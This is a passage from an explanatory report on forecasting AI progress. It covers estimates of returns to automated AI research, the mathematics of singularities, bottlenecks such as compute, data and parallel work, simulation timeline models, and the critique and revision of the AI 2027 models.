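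They also estimated research effort from OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. By their figures, the budget grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, the staff by 2.3 and software efficiency by 3.0. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as they assume, total effort grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, slightly faster than software efficiency. That gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold. If software efficiency had instead doubled every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example, the same inputs would give an *r* of 1.6. So even if the input figures are right, uncertainty about how fast software improved is enough to change whether *r* is above or below the threshold.

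There are good reasons to think the true value is lower than the central estimates. Software improved while training compute grew over the period the data cover, so some gains that researchers attribute to better methods may have needed more compute. The transformer, for example, improves large models far more than small ones. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would grow slowly or not at all. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if scarce experiment compute limits research as a Cobb-Douglas function implies, all their estimates fall by about two-thirds, to below 1.

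On the other hand, several omissions may make the estimates too low. Most studies leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better ways to use tools. Researchers' capability may also matter more than their number, since even a huge team of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. And OpenAI's staff use ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. Counting that effort would lower the estimated growth of the input and raise the estimate of *r*.

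Counting papers can understate or overstate the research that contributed to a field. Language models rely on residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision research. A count of language papers would leave that research out, but adding every vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language models.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. They also considered how an explosion could continue if every generation of AI needs a long training run. AI could speed up its own training, so each generation might arrive sooner than the last, although they did not suggest that this could go on forever.

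These studies support one another less than they appear to. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on estimates from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill count papers, as earlier work did. Ho and Whitfill think existing data has yielded most of what it can, and they recommend experiments instead, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

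All these values of *r* describe a company where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for today's mix of people and AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9% a point. Over a year in which the index rises by 14 points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity about sevenfold, while a 9% gain would multiply it a little over threefold. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself at present, but they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

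### Growth that speeds up without becoming infinite

In the standard equation, any growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of *A*. If each doubling of *A* added a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, progress would eventually grow faster than any exponential but would never become infinite. This could happen if each researcher benefited only slightly from having more colleagues. So growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be a remarkable acceleration, but it wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming.

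Ord's more important point is about generation time, the time between one improvement and the next one built with its help. The equation treats this time as zero, so slightly better software immediately speeds up the work on its successor. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy the new system first. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are.

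A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in which digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computer chips. They then run twice as fast on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If the generations instead took two years, one year, two-thirds of a year, half a year, and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

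The 17-month example runs into this problem by its third doubling, which takes 2.6 months, less time than a leading company's big training runs can take. The example could still happen, because one training run could deliver several doublings at once, and companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. For example, an AI could rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, though Ord expects such quick gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

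He considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He finds it quite plausible that progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research, and then accelerates as AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress would become exponential again, but much faster, and would finally level off near some limit. That limit might come from the training data, the chips or the design of neural networks, well before AI reached the highest intelligence possible.

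Progress could still accelerate greatly without a singularity. A lasting tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Li and colleagues calculate that software quality never becomes infinite if *r* is 1.39 and new software always takes three months to reach the automated researchers. But in that case, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every six and a half months.

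### How much luck changes the date

The calculations so far give a single date because they treat good ideas as arriving at predictable times. In the model by Li and colleagues, ideas arrive at random, more often as the software improves, and each one multiplies software quality by a certain factor. The threshold doesn't change, so an explosion is certain if *r* is above 1 and never happens if it is 1 or below. But the model gives a range of dates, and the width of that range depends on how much each idea improves the software.

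The table uses the same λ, β and initial rate of improvement as the 17-month example. The dates are when software quality would become infinite.

| Gain from each idea | Average date | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
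| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Good and bad luck average out when progress consists of many small ideas, but if it depends on a few large ones, a long wait for one of them can delay everything. If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, the upper rows are closer to the truth, but nobody has measured the typical size of an idea.

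The forecast's uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each idea doubles software quality, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed 12 months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while software took at least 5.6 months to double. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

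Uncertainty about *r* matters more than luck. Li and colleagues chose a distribution for *r* to match one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. Under that distribution, there is a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If *r* is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

Those long waits come from values of *r* barely above 1, at which progress accelerates too slowly to notice. If λ exceeded β by 0.01, and the first doubling took 4.5 months as before, all the doublings together would take 54 years. Because some possible values are so close to the threshold, the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, because their model leaves out limits on compute and data.

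## Checking what could hold progress back

The growth equation treats research labor as the only input an AI company needs. Researchers also need chips, data and time, and some of their tasks may remain hard to automate for years. Any of these could become a bottleneck, which is an input or task that AI labor cannot replace and that limits how fast research can go overall. A bottleneck can stop an acceleration even if *r* is above 1.

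Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, companies can at least estimate AI's share of tasks and its productivity, and both are rising. Forecasters disagree most about the strength of the bottlenecks.

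### Experiment compute

A company that multiplies its research labor but adds no chips soon has more ideas than it can test. Extra labor may partly make up for this, for example by designing smaller experiments or discarding bad ideas early. How far labor can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which Kwa used to relate code to other research work. The standard formula is

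F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labor and *γ* is the weight on compute.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, both start at 1, and *σ* is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With ten times the labor and the same compute, research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times its original level. With unlimited labor, the second term in the denominator vanishes, and effort only doubles. The table shows the results for other values of *σ*. The Cobb-Douglas case is *σ* = 1.

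| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 2.9x | 17x | 512x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | No limit |

Any value below 1 imposes a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that progress could speed up enormously before reaching it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for a company whose AI has replaced its researchers but whose chips stay the same. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r* be above 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, labor's weight times *r* must be above 1, so with equal weights an *r* of 1.39 gives only 0.7, which is too low. If *σ* is below 1, software progress eventually fades unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible, because it would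 mean human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

They estimated *σ* from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. When staff become more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimizes costs buys more compute per employee. If the relative price of staff doubles and compute per employee also doubles, *σ* is 1. If compute per employee more than doubles, *σ* is above 1.

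The first version of the model uses raw compute and gives a *σ* of 2.58, so labor can easily replace compute. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. *σ* can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A true value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

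An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training runs grow 100-fold. Labor is now 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and companies have bought far more compute per employee, so they seem to have substituted compute for labor. But an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest model's size now costs ten times as much, making it five times as expensive relative to labor. If companies kept running such experiments, they probably could not replace them with staff.

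We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

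The first version's estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu used a different method.

### The experiments that would settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labor instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

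Doubling labor would reveal little about *σ*. With equal weights, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if *σ* is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.46 if it is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. A hundredfold increase, which only AI labor makes practical, gives factors of 2, 10 and 30 for the same values of *σ*, and even a rough trial could distinguish those.

Choosing between the two versions also requires testing whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Teams could pick training methods using experiments at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size, then try their picks on a full-sized model. If the smallest experiments predict the best methods just as well when full-sized models get larger, raw compute is the right measure. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI could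 research better ways to extrapolate. In the second version, more efficient algorithms alone would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

### Methods that only work at large scale

Training compute could be a separate limit on progress, since some past software gains may have depended on its growth. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, have multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 for small ones.

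An extreme version of this idea sets a model's capability at *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips, so automated researchers could invent much better algorithms without making the model more capable.

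The reply is that researchers found methods suited to large models because their companies kept building larger ones. Only academic groups with few chips had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. Automated researchers at a company short of chips would have that reason too. This is plausible, but it means they would be finding methods of a kind the largest companies have had little practice developing.

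### Tasks that stay at human speed

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *S* times faster than people, and the rest stays at human speed. The total speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the work as a whole gets done only about 65% faster.

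| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The ceiling in the last column is 1 / (1 − *f*), as in Kwa's model. A company that automated nine-tenths of its research with superhuman AI (*f* = 0.9) could therefore speed up by at most a factor of ten.

Economic history partly supports this worry. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in major sectors of the US economy, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation has contributed to growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Growth has not exploded, because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. These estimates are preliminary and cover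 whole industries, so they may not apply to AI research, nearly all of which takes place on computers.

The ceiling also rises as AI learns new tasks. Moving from 90% to 99% automation raises it tenfold, and automating the last human task removes it, which is one way progress could jump. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human-only share of research by *μ*%.

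Combining that idea with the growth equation gives a rough test. If nothing can stand in for the human tasks, the human workforce stays the same size, and AI labor is plentiful, research effort grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − *f*), and progress accelerates only if *μ* × *r* is above 1. With *r* at 1.39, each doubling of software quality would have to cut the human-only share by about 40% for progress to accelerate, for instance from 10% to 6% and then to under 4%. Nobody has measured *μ*, and the model leaves out training and experiment compute.

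### Whether progress can feed itself before full automation

Progress might accelerate before AI research is fully automated if other fields also speed up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

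Feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain one another. Suppose 1% better software makes software improve 0.8% faster in absolute terms, and the same figure for chips is 0.7%. Both figures are below 1%, so each field's growth rate would fall if it relied only on its own progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, two such fields accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects (how much progress in each speeds up the other) exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1%. Here the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. If 1% better software also makes chips improve 0.3% faster, and 1% better chips do the same for software, the cross-effects multiply to 0.09 and both fields accelerate.

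In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation relies on hardware and investment as well as software, so it doesn't show that software progress could explode if hardware stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

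For AI to sustain an acceleration already, with no growth in staff or compute, Cunningham and colleagues require three numbers to multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI;
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72.

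They set the first number at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, the threshold of about 15% a point. At that level, doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

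For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its total research effort by 15%. The estimate of 9% a point comes from taking the 4x figure reported by Anthropic's staff at face value and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8.

The threshold is less certain than either percentage suggests. Some estimates that include every stage of development find that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so AI would already have passed it. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency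 only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

The newest survey figures are no more decisive. Anthropic's informal polls in October gave an average of 12x, three times the 4x from March. If the index rose by 8 points over those seven months, in line with Epoch AI's trend, the gain was about 15% per index point. If Anthropic was improving twice as fast as that trend, the gain was about 7% per point. Both percentages probably overstate the gain in total research effort, which also depends on compute.

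A company could also pass the test and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a model's computing is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, cutting that process's computing by a factor of ten raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Cutting it to zero only doubles efficiency. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

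### Long training runs

Even a fully automated company may have to wait for its models to train. Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most important process that takes time no matter how many researchers there are. This wait is a practical example of the delay between generations that Ord describes.

If training runs take three months each and happen one after another, there can be four generations of models a year. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, each generation would add 3.5 points. For overall progress to be ten times faster, each would have to add 35 points, much more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The automated researchers would also have to plan each generation using the abilities of the previous one.

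Better algorithms can shorten the training runs, but only if the company gives up some of the capability it could have had. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time or put twice the effective compute into a run of the same length. With a fourfold gain, it could halve the run and still double the effective compute, though keeping the original length would quadruple it.

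Researchers can avoid waiting for a full training run by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much improvement this allows. They found no direct evidence on the extent to which training time limits progress.

### Putting millions of researchers to work at once

Millions of automated researchers help only if they can do different useful things. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. Doubling its workers, machines and materials at least doubles its output, because the new half can copy what the old half does. But two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper.

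Trammell separates two limits. First, many experiments consist of steps that must run in sequence, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. The second limit is how many researchers can coordinate their work. Technologies such as Anthropic's agent teams raise this limit by letting one project use more compute productively.

Automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. But Trammell argues that coordination would still have a limit, and that raising it is another research problem. Copies also tend to share biases, so adding more may bring few new ideas until companies learn to make them more varied.

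What happens next depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual growth equation holds.
- If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

The threshold has the same form as the one for human-only tasks. With *r* at 1.39, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once has to rise by about 65% with each doubling of software quality. If it rises by less, progress slows once the number of researchers reaches that limit.

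A small test by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, hints at a related problem. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Humans kept making progress, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed.

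That result comes from a single run, and it measures spending rather than the number of agents working together. Trammell proposes a cleaner experiment that would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that point moves.

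### Data

Models have learned largely from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them.

In mathematics and coding, companies have reduced this dependence through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. Much of AI research suits the same approach, because an agent can change a piece of training code and quickly measure the result. Biology often requires slow, expensive laboratory work.

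Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most supposed algorithmic progress came from better data. Even if Millidge is right, future progress depends on which kind of data matters. Better filtering of internet text seems to help only once, whereas AI might be able to build an endless supply of new practice tasks.

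A shortage could therefore hold back AI's other abilities while AI research accelerates. AI could reach SAR, which covers only AI research, well before TED-AI, which covers nearly all mental work. Forecasters who look for the acceleration in economic statistics could miss it.

### The case that progress will stall

The replies to the individual objections all depend on something other than more labor. Experiments must predict more from less compute, the share of work that only humans can do must shrink, coordination must get better, and practice tasks must replace internet text. If even one of these fails, it could limit the rest, so a sceptic doesn't need to show that any particular bottleneck is decisive.

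AI progress has also always depended on rapid growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because electricity, investment and eventually the size of the economy limit what companies can build. Local opposition is already limiting construction too, with developers canceling at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

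On this view, AI would speed up the easily checked parts of research and make progress a few times faster for a while, but the parts that AI helps with least would then limit the overall speed. With compute growing more slowly, researchers could not add enough of it to get around those limits. The sceptic can accept every report of large productivity gains in coding and still expect this outcome.

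One part of this case, that AI's help with research would have little effect on the pace of progress, was probably wrong. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, and METR had found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

But a growth spurt would look the same at this stage, because the sceptic expects AI to help most with well-specified tasks. The company's compute was also growing throughout. If progress keeps accelerating when growth in compute slows, the sceptic is wrong about the most important point. No leading company has yet published results from such a period.

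| Bottleneck | What it would look like in data | Observed so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Labor rises much faster than chips, but research results barely improve | Unclear. Past spending supports opposite conclusions, and one Anthropic researcher named compute as a remaining limit |
| Training compute | New methods help large models but add little at a fixed size | Partly. Efficiency has grown faster for large models, perhaps because companies chose to build them |
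| Hard-to-automate tasks | AI does more of the work, but total output levels off as people spend their time on the few tasks left | Partly. People still do nearly all high-level planning at OpenAI, but no leveling off is visible |
| Long training runs | Better AI researchers no longer shorten the time between major improvements | No direct evidence, though leading runs can still take three months or more |
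| Limits on parallel work | Adding agents produces repeated work and few new results | Not at company scale. In one small test, agents' gains flattened as spending rose |
| Scarce data | Abilities with quick automatic checks improve much faster than others | Partly. Companies already rely on self-generated practice in mathematics and coding |
| Money, power and politics | Growth in compute slows, and AI progress slows with it | Some canceled data centers, but total computing capacity was still growing rapidly in 2026 |

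## Simulation models that produce dates, and how they were revised

Forecasting a date requires combining capability trends, labor uplift, the feedback loop and the bottlenecks, all of which are uncertain. A simulation model links them with equations. The modelers give each uncertain input a range of values and say how likely each value is. A computer then picks one value for every input, runs the equations forward and records when AI reaches a milestone. It repeats this thousands of times with new values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If half of the runs reach the milestone before 2030, the model's median is 2030.

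*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. It forecasts AC from three inputs: the current uplift (how many times faster AI makes coding), how fast the uplift grows, and the uplift at which AC arrives. The model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that comes from AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model puts AC in May 2028.

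The table varies the first two inputs around Kokotajlo's values.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | February 2028 | October 2028 | February 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3x | July 2027 | December 2027 | October 2028 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is May 2028. The earliest date is 10 months before the median and the latest is 21 months after it. The same asymmetry gives simulations a long tail of late dates.

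All nine dates come from the same formula, so they are all too early if AI's help grows more slowly once only the hardest coding is left. Running the simulation more times won't reveal this error.

### Early models based on compute

The first models of this kind started from an estimate of how much compute AI would need to match a human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2023 Tom Davidson used a similar compute requirement but included AI speeding up research before that requirement was met, and got a date of about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a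 decade earlier.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project released its own model at the end of December 2025. It has 33 parameters and divides the future into three stages.

**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with AC. Users guess how long an 80% time horizon AC requires, and the model extends METR's trend to that length. This sets the effective compute that AC requires, and the date depends on how soon a company reaches it. Slower growth in chips, investment or hiring makes the date later, while help from AI makes it earlier. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105% by default, because one that levelled off at 100% would always leave some coding to people.

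The second stage, **automating research taste**, runs from AC to SAR. Automated coders set up experiments faster, but the compute available for experiments soon limits how much that helps. After that, progress depends on picking better experiments. Lifland most recently estimated that a company's top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher does. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

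Once AI does all the research, better research taste produces better AI, which in turn has better taste, but new ideas also get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, better taste alone doesn't make up for this, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The inputs are so uncertain, though, that the doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs, each doubling takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 0.7 was the typical ratio in the model behind *AI 2027*.

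If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take 45 months in total when each takes 20% longer than the last, and 17 months when each takes 30% less time. The slower runs can still reach ASI because the company's compute keeps growing in the model.

The project's forecasters adjust the model's results before publishing their forecasts. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data, neither of which the model includes. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of going from AC to ASI within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

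### One setting that moves the date by 21 years

The most influential input in the first stage is how much effective compute must grow to double the time horizon, compared with the growth needed for the previous doubling.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured for the early Mythos Preview in March 2026. It assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that AC arrives at a horizon of either one work-year (2,000 hours) or three work-years.

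| Length of each doubling compared with the last | AC at one work-year | AC at three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | April 2028 | June 2028 |
| The same | April 2029 | November 2029 |
| 10% longer | December 2030 | April 2032 |
| 20% longer | September 2033 | September 2036 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only two months to the forecast if doubling times shrink, but years if they grow. According to Kwa, changing only the trend in doubling times moves AC from 2028 to 2049 in the full model. With Kokotajlo's other inputs from December 2025, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

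The project gives two arguments for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The second is that the skills needed for long tasks carry over to longer ones.

The first argument depends on what a horizon means. If it is the time a person would need, an AI only has to match people to have an infinite horizon. If it is a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps, there may always be a harder task, and an infinite horizon makes little sense. METR measures human time, which favors the project's reading. But the argument shows only that doubling times must eventually shrink, and a forecast for the next few years depends on when they start shrinking.

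### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined to settle this setting and built a model without them, which appeared in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

The first adds compute to the growth equation from the discussion of feedback loops. *S* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *L* / (1 − *f*) is therefore the human labor for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute matter, and β has the same meaning as before.

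The second equation calculates automation, the share of tasks AI can do, from effective compute, *C* × *S*. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises from there. Nobody has measured *v*. Under Kwa's range of values for *v*, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

The forecast date depends heavily on where *v* falls in that range. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's estimates, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year. Automation then reaches 99% around the end of 2028 with the most favorable value of *v*, in the autumn of 2031 with a middle value, and in the spring of 2034 with the least favorable. The full model's median is late 2032, partly because growth in staff and compute slows after 2029.

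Kwa assumes that software has no built-in tendency to improve faster and faster, that AI never automates the last tasks, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work. These assumptions push the date later. Kwa also combines labor and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, which pushes the date earlier. The AI Futures Model instead uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which implies a ceiling on the progress possible from adding only labor or only compute. Kwa thinks this difference matters little, because the ratio of labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

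The smaller model treats research taste as part of the same work as coding, so it can't be used to forecast takeoff. In most runs, research output still rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

This agreement between models is fairly weak evidence, because Kwa based the equations on the AI Futures Model and took the input ranges from other timeline models and from informally asking people. Kwa also doubted that anyone could test the model against earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. But Kwa's version shows that a date in the early 2030s didn't depend on shrinking doubling times or superhuman research taste.

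### titotal's criticism of the *AI 2027* models

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of this kind of forecasting. It examined the two models that the AI Futures Project had published with *AI 2027*. Those models gave dates for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding the AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. This is a stricter milestone than AC.

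titotal argued that a model should have a strong theoretical justification or a good record against existing data before anyone bases life decisions on it, and that these models had neither. Many different curves fit METR's past measurements, including some that never lead to superhuman coders soon. The models also did badly when titotal ran them backward, implying implausible values for how much AI had sped up research in earlier years. And the authors had given 45% of the weight to a time horizon that grew faster than exponentially, with little argument for doing so.

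The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded part of this. The poor fit to earlier years came largely from a bug in the code that calculated AI's help with research, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. Fixing every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, plus some smaller ones, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

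The authors stood by the rest. They now thought they should have given *more* weight to faster-than-exponential growth. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but replied that people have to act on some guess about AI. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school relies on a forecast, even without putting a number on it. In their view, a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

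The median moved by more than two years after outsiders read the code, so it was never precise enough to plan around. But the critics could find the errors only because the authors had published the code, and a forecast based on intuition can't be checked that way. titotal's objection about curves has held up best. Neither the corrections nor the new model could show which curve was right, so the project eventually looked for ways to rely less on time horizons.

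### What caused each revision

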